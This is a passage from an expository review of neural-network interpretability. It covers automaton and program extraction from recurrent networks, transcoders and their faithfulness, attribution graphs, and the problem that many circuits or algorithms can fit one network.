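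This method recovered all seven languages in a standard benchmark in under two seconds each. It also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method quickly found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing for 400 seconds found no such error. Clustering the network's hidden vectors with k-means, using up to 100 clusters, gave an automaton that rejected every string.

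The method disproved the simple account of the email network but never found a good automaton to replace it. The last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

Even when this method succeeds, its result is a functional approximation. L* builds the final automaton from the network's outputs, and the method uses the boxes only to find informative strings. Merging equivalent states, as Omlin and Giles did, also makes an automaton match the network's mechanism less closely. A parity network might represent "no 1s yet" and "two 1s" differently, but the merged automaton would have one state for both.

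### Programs from hidden states

A table with thousands of rows is hardly easier to understand than a list of weights. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces MIPS, a method that turns such tables into short Python programs. MIPS first finds a very small recurrent network that solves the task perfectly, then simplifies the network's weights. Next, it clusters the hidden vectors and tries to label each cluster with bits or, if the clusters form a regular grid, with whole numbers. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the transitions and outputs.

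For parity, MIPS produced a program with one variable, which it updates with a single XOR at each step. This expresses the two states and four transitions in one line. For adding two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden vectors fell into four tight clusters. MIPS labelled them with two bits, the digit to output and the carry, and found these rules for each new pair of digits c and d:

new output = carry XOR c XOR d

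new carry = 1 if carry + c + d is more than 1, and otherwise 0.

This is ordinary column addition. The activations determine the clusters but not their labels. Four clusters can receive the four two-bit labels in 24 ways, and MIPS chooses the assignment that gives the shortest program.

A recurrent network could learn all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of them. Some failures had a simple cause, such as noise that put a few wrong entries in the table, but others were more fundamental. In tasks that required finding the most frequent number so far, the networks stored information in continuous values, so there was no finite set of states to find.

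Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program's outputs were always correct, a criterion that does not test the network's steps. For binary addition, they also proved that the program adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly, but the proof would apply to the network only if the network followed the program's transitions on every input. The parity network with a weight of 0.9 shows that a network can score perfectly on shorter strings and still fail to follow the program's transitions on longer ones.

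Simplifying the weights also affects what the program describes. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the program extracted without simplification contains constants such as 190 and 480, and its variables mix several quantities. With simplification, the program stores the five numbers and adds them. Most of the simplifying steps only change the coordinates of the hidden space, like the transformations Braun and colleagues studied, so the simplified program may still be true of the original network. The mapping from the program's variables to the network's units must then include the change of coordinates.

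### States in transformers

Recent work has examined how networks develop such states and whether transformers have them too. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that report the parity of a sequence as they read it. Some networks trained only on short sequences learned to handle sequences of any length. They first fitted a tree, which has a separate branch for each sequence and so does not cover longer ones, and then generalised. Two states are enough to track parity at any length.

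Extraction is harder for transformers because they do not carry one hidden vector from symbol to symbol. Their attention layers can use information from every earlier position, so the state at one position need not produce the state at the next. A transformer can overcome this by writing out intermediate answers, which then become part of its input. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports evidence of automata in GPT-2 models that do this. Units in a late layer of the smallest model could be sorted by the transition rule they supported, and the study also found automata in a much larger version.

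The evidence is more mixed when transformers don't write out their steps. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares transformers trained on three artificial languages. For two of them, the transformers predicted perfectly, and their hidden vectors separated the states of the matching automaton. For the third, the vectors mixed the states together, and accuracy peaked at 98.3%. This is consistent with the transformer not having learned the third automaton, but separated states alone do not show that a transformer uses them.

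*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) added two useful checks: a comparison with an untrained network and swaps of activation vectors. The training sequences came from a process with four hidden states, each of which produces visible symbols with certain probabilities. X trained small transformers to predict the next symbol, sorted their activation vectors into four clusters, and compared the transitions between clusters with the true probabilities. The table's first three numeric columns give the mismatch between the two, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows how much more the output changed after a swap with a vector from a different cluster than after a swap within the same cluster.

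| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the clearest case, an untrained transformer gave almost the same transitions as a trained one. Anyone who compared the trained network only with shuffled labels would have credited training with structure that existed before it. Training made a clear difference only in the moderate case. The swaps show that the clusters affect the network's predictions, at least when the symbols are informative, but they don't show that the state at one position causes the state at the next. X likewise concludes that the results do not support describing the transformer's whole computation as a simple state machine.

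### Merging units instead of inputs

In a feedforward network, the steps run from layer to layer. *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) traces the activations for each input through the layers and combines the resulting paths into a decision tree. SpArX (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) shrinks a network by merging units that behave alike, but keeps the network's form.

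Their example is an XOR network with four hidden units, which have these activations:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cluster analyses of NETtalk and Elman's network grouped inputs that the layer treats alike by comparing the rows of a table like this one. Here that gives {00, 11}, {01} and {10}, as in Network A. SpArX compares the columns to find units that do nearly the same job, which gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. It then replaces each group with one unit, averaging the incoming weights and biases and adding up the outgoing weights. The result is a smaller network that still has operations as well as groups.

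Ayoobi and colleagues score this smaller network on two measures, and lower is better for both. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the two networks' outputs. Structural unfaithfulness also includes the squared difference between each original hidden unit and the unit that replaced it.

The XOR example shows why it helps to have both scores. The merged units hold 1.75 on 01 and 1.9 on 10. If the units in each pair have equal output weights, merging them leaves every output unchanged, so input-output unfaithfulness is 0. Structural unfaithfulness is

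0.05² + 0.05² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.325,

because the original units did not have identical values.

Ayoobi and colleagues compared SpArX on three standard datasets with HAP, a method that shrinks networks by removing unimportant weights. When both methods cut the networks by 80%, input-output unfaithfulness on breast-cancer data was 0.21 for SpArX and 1.00 for HAP, and structural unfaithfulness was 2.34 for SpArX and 116.20 for HAP. The comparison favours SpArX because HAP was not designed to preserve the activations of individual units. SpArX also matched outputs around individual inputs more closely than LIME did on all three datasets.

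The structural score is a better measure than fidelity because a surrogate that ignores the hidden units can score well only by accident. But it compares activations only on the chosen inputs and involves no interventions. Two units that agree on all those inputs may differ on others, and merging them would then remove a distinction that the network uses.

### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

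In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to accounts built from activations when the inputs change. They trained two-layer transformers on the same kind of bracket task that Wen and colleagues used, with 200,000 strings, 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The test sets contained familiar arrangements of brackets with the types changed, new arrangements, and strings with deeper nesting than any in training. The original networks were almost perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

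The second attention layer finds the latest unmatched opening bracket by comparing two kinds of vector, a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways and ran the rest of the network as usual:

- **Clustering.** They applied k-means to the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, then replaced each vector with the nearest cluster centre.
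- **Dimension reduction.** They kept only the few directions that captured most of the variation in the same vectors.
- **One-hot attention.** They made each position attend only to its highest-scoring key, which requires no fitting to data.

Most query clusters corresponded to a particular nesting depth, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. This suggested that the head attended to an earlier bracket at the current depth, as in an algorithm other researchers had written by hand for this task.

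On familiar arrangements, the simplified networks behaved much like the originals, and even with four of the 32 dimensions they made the same prediction almost every time. Networks simplified by either clustering or dimension reduction matched the originals less well on new arrangements and deeper nesting. An eight-dimensional version failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. It kept coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost some finer information about depth. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

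One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes answered wrongly even when it gave the right bracket the most attention, because it also attended to other brackets. As with Omlin and Giles's automata, replacing graded values with discrete ones removed some of the network's errors.

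Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next character in Java programs. Reducing the dimensions of one head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large for words that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy such words reduced agreement with the original model on them to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But there was no visible gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code often reveals the type of bracket. The networks were small and each experiment simplified only one part, so the gaps may differ in size for large models or whole circuits.

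An account built from internal data can fail in this way for at least two reasons. The centres and directions came from training strings, so they need not preserve distinctions between depths that never occurred there. Including deeper strings might help, but clustering and dimension reduction also tend to discard features that contribute little to the overall variation, even when those features are present in the sample and important for difficult inputs.

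Replacing each key and query with its cluster centre is an intervention that tests the claim that the head uses only each vector's cluster. The claim nearly holds on familiar arrangements, and one could restrict it to those. But the replacement fails on new arrangements, which shows that the head can use differences within a cluster, so the claim is false as a general account of the head's steps. The coarser claim that the head attends to the latest unmatched bracket at the current depth may still be true.

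## Readable substitutes for parts of a network

Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention layer and ran the rest of the network as usual. Researchers now often replace one part of a network in the same way, using a component trained to imitate that part in a form people can inspect. In language models they mostly replace the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the layers of hidden units that follow the attention layers. A single hidden unit in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units. A readable substitute has far more units than the MLP, called features, but uses only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name.

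Researchers train a substitute on the inputs and outputs of the part it replaces, just as they train a surrogate on those of a whole network. The substitute is therefore a functional approximation of that part, even when researchers use it to describe the mechanism of the whole network.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector and tries to reproduce the same vector from a few active features. A transcoder takes an MLP's input, x, and tries to reproduce the MLP's output. It computes its features as z = ReLU(W_in·x + b_in), and training minimises

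‖MLP(x) − (W_out·z + b_out)‖² + λ·Σ z_i.

The first term is the error in the output. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders trained on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

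A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains, and that description can be clumsy without being false. A transcoder also implies that the layer computes its output by having each feature detect one pattern in the input and add one vector to the output. This account of the layer can be false even when the transcoder's outputs match the layer's.

### A transcoder that memorises

Chris Olah, of Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a small example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). The example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU units per number, as Network A does for x1 − x2. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these units.

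Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now developed a feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p:

p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b),

where λ and b are here the feature's own scale and threshold. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the input p gives p·x = 3, the feature takes the value 1, and the output is exactly p. The layer contains nothing like this feature, because it handles each position separately.

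Memorising p lowers the sparsity penalty, because the memorised answer needs only one active feature on p, while the layer's own method needs three. Olah found that such memorising features depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly training penalises active features. Real models probably memorise some of their training data too, and a transcoder should then have a matching feature. But we cannot tell from the transcoder's low error on p whether the layer memorised p or only the transcoder did.

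Olah calls the work very preliminary, but gives a reason to expect such differences to be limited. Each transcoder replaces only one step of the model's computation and must then match the model's values. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The memorising feature stops matching the layer when the input changes slightly. If x1 rises by 0.1 from its value in p, the layer's first output rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same. With the constants above, the memorising feature raises all three outputs by 0.1.

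A layer's Jacobian is the table of all such responses, with one entry for each pairing of an input with an output. For the first three positions at p, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the feature's has ones everywhere. Olah proposes adding a penalty for the difference,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which sums the squared differences between entries and is 6 in this example. Computing full Jacobians is expensive, so Olah compares the two layers' responses to a change in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three positions remained slightly distorted.

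The Jacobian penalty has limits even in principle. A transcoder can satisfy it easily with features that have large weights and very negative biases, which affect the derivatives while barely activating. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten units that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one large response for the active concept and nine small ones that are by-products of the sharing, and a perfect match would reproduce all ten.

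Derivatives also describe only a network's behaviour. Networks A and C, for example, have the same derivatives for all positive inputs but take different steps. This matters more when one substitute covers several layers than when the substitute and the original each have a single hidden layer of ReLU units. In the single-layer case, derivatives at many inputs provide a good deal of information about the weights, much as the creases do in Rolnick and Kording's method.

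### From transcoders to a replacement model

To describe a whole language model, researchers replace all its MLPs at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. They assembled the replacement model as follows:

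1. Train the transcoder on activations from the original model, minimising the squared error over all the MLPs plus a sparsity penalty.
2. Run the model with its own attention layers, but put the transcoder's reconstruction in place of each MLP's output.
3. Let later features read the values that result, including any errors from earlier layers.

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for each token. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

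That figure measures fidelity to the original model on a deliberately hard set of cases. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Barez and colleagues still cited the figure in 2026, but cautioned that it comes from a fairly small model and short passages.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer's performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for two language models. This score measures how much of the influence on an output runs through features instead of error terms, so it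 is not directly comparable with the 50%.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt and add each layer's reconstruction error back in. The substitute's outputs then match the original network's exactly, but this is no evidence for the features, because a transcoder with random weights would also match after the same correction.

An attribution graph of this corrected model shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For example, the original model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG".

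The graph cannot show why the model attended to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which the model finds that word because it follows "Aunt".

Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph left out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also has this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

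*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages such shortcuts, and reports a toy model in which a transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. Suppose one layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the next checks whether both are true. Only four combinations of binary inputs give "yes". A cross-layer transcoder can assign one early feature to each combination and write the answer directly into the second layer's output. This extra output adds little to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's output weights taken together as one vector. A second output as large as the first raises that length from 1 to about 1.41, whereas a separate feature would bring the total to 2.

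### A transformer with known features

In most language models, nobody knows which features a transcoder should find. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) therefore builds readable units into a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 hidden units, but only the eight most active can contribute for any token. The units were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. Descriptions written by a language model predicted when a unit would be active with 87% accuracy, against 61% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

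Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of these MLPs, with the same number of features and the same limit of eight. For each hidden unit, they took the vector it adds to the output and found the most similar vector among the learned features.

| | Error in reproducing the output | Average cosine similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
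| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder left only 1% of the output's variation unexplained, but a similarity of 0.709 means that its vectors were about 45 degrees from the true ones. Random vectors would score roughly 0.23 on this test, because each true vector has 8,192 candidates to match. The transcoder therefore recovered much of the true vectors' structure, but far less than its low error suggests.

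This is strong evidence that a small error does not establish the mechanism, because the transcoder had the same form as the MLP and could have matched it exactly by copying its weights. Part of the gap may come from rare units, which count as much as common ones in the average similarity but hardly affect the error.

The result also supports using transcoders rather than sparse autoencoders. Transcoders kept their advantage under other limits on the number of active features and other ways of enforcing sparsity. Having to predict an output from an input seems to rule out some convenient but false sets of features.

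### Features that copy hidden units

In ordinary language models, transcoders can be checked in a different way, by comparing their features with the hidden units they were meant to improve on. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this for 13 published transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single hidden unit. The table gives the results for one family of models, at a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

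| Model | Neuron features, share of all features | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features were much less common in early layers. Where they occurred, they matched the original layer's derivatives better than other features did. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together. Neuron features have some built-in advantage because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over hidden units. But a feature that correctly combined several units could also have matched it, and the similarity of 0.05 suggests that few did.

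The other features also depended more on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice, starting from different random weights, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the second run, and about half of those were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, the features that did not copy a unit often stayed close to their random starting weights.

Next they built replacement models without transcoders, keeping only the most active hidden units in each MLP and passing the result through a trained linear map. These models reproduced the MLPs' outputs less accurately than the transcoder models did, but their next-token probabilities were closer to the original's. This is a clear case where matching each layer more closely did not make the whole model more faithful, although the comparison somewhat favours the hidden units, because training adjusted the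 linear map to match the original's probabilities.

Transcoders did capture some patterns that single units miss. For common two-word phrases, such as "public health", the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best hidden unit almost never did. In another example, the transcoder combined two to four units, each with several meanings, into a clean feature for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such features or they exist only in the transcoder.

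### Guarantees for a range of inputs

All these scores are averages over sampled text, so they do not limit how badly a substitute can fail on an input nobody tried. Despite its title, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does not prove that interpretation is impossible. It offers a way to bound the error over a whole set of inputs. A transcoder T is δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set H if

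|MLP(x)_j − T(x)_j| ≤ δ for every x in H and every output j.

Ladner and Althoff build H by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms and including all the activation vectors that lie between the resulting ones. A verifier, a program that calculates what a network can output over a whole region, then certifies an upper bound on the worst error. A search for inputs that produce large errors gives a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing error is not just a result of the verifier overestimating it. But H also contains vectors that no sentence produces, and the worst case may be one of them.

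Retraining can reduce the error. Training a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the certified error by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%.

The features themselves were less stable. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For transcoders in four models, replacing one word with a synonym gave average overlaps of 0.57 to 0.79, and rewriting the sentence gave 0.31 to 0.54. An overlap of 0.31 means that nine or ten of the 20 features remained. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features for that sense of "culture", but replacing another word in the sentence with a synonym activated features for workplace culture instead.

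Such changes do not always mean the substitute is inaccurate, because a faithful substitute should reflect changes in the original, and replacing one word changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases. After retraining, the verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. Even a δ of 0 would establish only a perfect functional approximation on H.

### Testing the hypotheses on the original

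Defenders of substitutes can accept most of this, because they need not treat a substitute as the final explanation. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to suggest hypotheses, such as "this feature activates that one", then test them by intervening on the original model. When they removed one feature's contribution, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

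*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applied the same strategy, using transcoders to examine what further training had changed in a model that reasons in writing, and found features linked to hesitation. Removing them from the substitute cut the length of its responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original model also shortened its responses, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

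*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to image generators, and people judged the results without knowing which images came from an intervention. Altering features chosen from an attribution graph corrected a habitual colour more often than altering the target feature alone. In these tests, a transcoder replaced the layer containing the altered feature while the other layers ran as usual, so the interventions were not quite on the original model.

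Where researchers intervene in a network determines what they can test. Adding a feature's vector to a layer's output tests what later layers do with that vector, but not how the layer produces it. In Olah's example, adding p to the output would affect later layers in the same way whether or not the layer had memorised p. To test the memorising feature itself, researchers have to change the layer's input, for instance by raising x1 alone and checking whether the second output changes.

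Researchers also cannot use interventions to test hypotheses that nobody has thought of. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a disguised request for malicious software, which it refused. Error terms took up almost the whole graph for the disguised words, so the graph provided no hypothesis to test about how the model had recognised the request.

### Decomposing the weights

One way to avoid imitation is to take apart the weights that the network already has. Barez and colleagues list two projects from 2025, led by Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, among attempts to find better units of analysis. Both write a network's weights as a sum of components,

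W = P1 + P2 + … + Pn,

and look for components that are individually simple, with only a few needed for any one input. To check whether a component is needed, they remove it and see whether the output changes. Because the components add up to the original weights, no part of the network is missing from the description. The early tests used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers largely knew.

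A related proposal, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, replaces an MLP with a set of operations, such as rotating a vector, and uses only a few for each input. It may suit arithmetic better than a list of features does, but it is still trained to match the MLP's outputs.

Network A is small enough to decompose by hand. The weights into its hidden units form the table

W = [1, −1; −1, 1],

with one row per unit. We can split W into its two rows, so that one component supplies h1 and the other h2. The input 10 then needs only the first component, 01 needs only the second, and 00 and 11 need neither. But we can also keep W as one component that computes x1 − x2 and sends it to the two units with opposite signs. The inputs 10 and 01 both need this component, and again 00 and 11 do not.

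Both decompositions add up exactly to W, and neither needs more than one component for any input. The components are also equally simple in the usual mathematical sense, since each takes one weighted sum of the inputs and outputs multiples of it. The first decomposition describes two separate comparisons, while the second describes one comparison that two units share.

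## Whether there is one mechanism to find

Both ways of splitting Network A's weights meet the same criteria, so examining a network's internals does not always identify a single explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations and ask whether only one explanation of a network can meet the field's criteria. Interventions can rule out some explanations that fit every output, but they may still leave several that differ about the steps of the computation.

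### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, and searched for its explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search tested every subset of the network's units and connections with the rest deleted, and kept the subsets that still computed XOR perfectly. It then assigned each unit a logic gate by dividing its activations into low and high values, and kept the interpretations that were consistent from layer to layer. The search found 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

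In the algorithm-first search, they took two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of units that could hold each formula's intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula.

A small change to Network B shows where such numbers come from. Suppose we replace h1 with two identical copies, each with an output weight of 0.5, and count any output above 0.25 as a 1 and any other output as a 0. Deleting one copy changes the outputs for 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 0.5, 0.5, −1, which still count as 0, 1, 1, 0. Three sets of hidden units are therefore perfect circuits: all three units, h2 with the first copy, and h2 with the second copy.

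The copies can also be interpreted differently, even though they do exactly the same thing. Each holds 0, 1 or 2. Grouping 1 with 2 makes a copy mean "at least one input is 1", and grouping 1 with 0 makes it mean "both inputs are 1". The account stays consistent as long as one copy has the "at least one" interpretation.

Some of the 45,543 explanations may differ this slightly. Two circuits are also compatible if each is only claimed to be sufficient when the rest of the network is removed. They conflict when someone presents one as *the* circuit that the intact network uses. The two formulas are a more serious problem because they have different intermediate steps, yet both passed the standard test.

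When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

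Larger networks are harder to search, but there are reasons to expect the same problem in them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few connections in common can reproduce the same behaviour. Thirty connections have over a billion subsets, and many of these must add up to nearly the same output score. These subsets all give the same answer if that answer leads by more than the differences between their scores. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of hidden units in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

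### When any algorithm fits

To match an algorithm's variables to a network that spreads them over many units, researchers first express a layer's activation vector h in new coordinates, φ(h). They then swap some of these coordinates and convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates taken from another input).

The function φ has to be invertible, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors, that some setting of each layer produces each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

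For example, suppose we give Network B an idle third unit, h3 = x1, with an output weight of 0. Another algorithm for the same task sets u to 1 if only x1 is 1, sets v to 1 if only x2 is 1, and returns 1 if either u or v is 1. Network B counts its inputs and never computes u or v. But with the idle unit, the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce four different hidden vectors: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1). A lookup table can therefore assign the right u and v to each vector, along with an extra value to distinguish 00 from 11, since u and v are 0 for both.

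If we run the network on 01 but take u from 10, both u and v are 1. This never happens on an ordinary run, so the table can pair this combination with any unused hidden vector. If we choose (3, 1, 0), the output is 3 − 2 = 1, as the algorithm requires. Three other combinations occur only after swaps, and we can choose vectors for them in the same way. The algorithm then passes every test, but only because we used its answers to write the table. This method would fail on the original Network B, which gives 01 and 10 the same hidden vector.

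Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like Wang and colleagues' example about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. When φ was flexible, itself a neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied much of the computation that the researchers were looking for in them. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task correctly.

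### Putnam's rock

Philosophers encountered a similar problem in the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states during the seven minutes form seven separate groups, s1 to s7. Suppose we want an automaton that alternates between states A and B. We define

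A = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

B = s2 or s4 or s6,

and the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must do more than match one run. If the system were in state A under other conditions, it would still have to move to B, and the same goes for transitions that never come up during the run. Putnam's construction does not ensure this for the rock.

Chalmers shows that this requirement is still too weak. A system that records all its inputs, and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For instance, if such a system always outputs 0, it implements an automaton that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. To exclude such cases, Chalmers turns to automata whose states have several components, and requires each component to have its own physical region. False implementations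 are still conceivable, but they would have to grow enormously. With three components, one would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) interpret Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. The stronger version survives Chalmers's first reply because φ is correct under interventions as well as on ordinary runs. It avoids his second reply because φ can mix all of a layer's units before dividing the result into variables. Chalmers had warned that the extra structure would be lost if each component could depend on the whole system through an arbitrary mapping.

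*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of a program's run over a finite period. This claim is less of a threat to explanations of neural networks, because researchers can run a network again on other inputs. Chalmers also accepts that one system can implement several automata at once, but holds that computational descriptions would be empty only if every system implemented every automaton.

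### Limits on the mapping

The strictest limit requires each variable to have its own units, much as Chalmers requires each component to have its own region. This excludes the lookup table, but also true accounts of networks that spread variables over shared units.

A common compromise is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. It rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information along directions in activation space. The Pythia experiments give it some support. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify linearity from this observation, and they cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly.

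Linear maps can also find a false mechanism. In Network B with its idle unit, let

u = h3 − h2, v = h1 − h2 − h3.

On the four binary inputs, u is 1 only for 10 and v is 1 only for 01. Their sum is h1 − 2·h2, the network's output, so swapping u or v always has the effect that Network A's comparing algorithm requires. Under this map, the network therefore appears to compare its inputs, although it counts them. The map depends on the idle unit to tell 01 from 10, but deleting that unit would not change any output.

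One remedy is to require every unit in the mapping to contribute to the output, since a part that never affects the output is not part of the mechanism that produces it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three other precautions: giving each variable a separate group of parts, penalising accounts that omit real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that contrived mappings can still be accepted.

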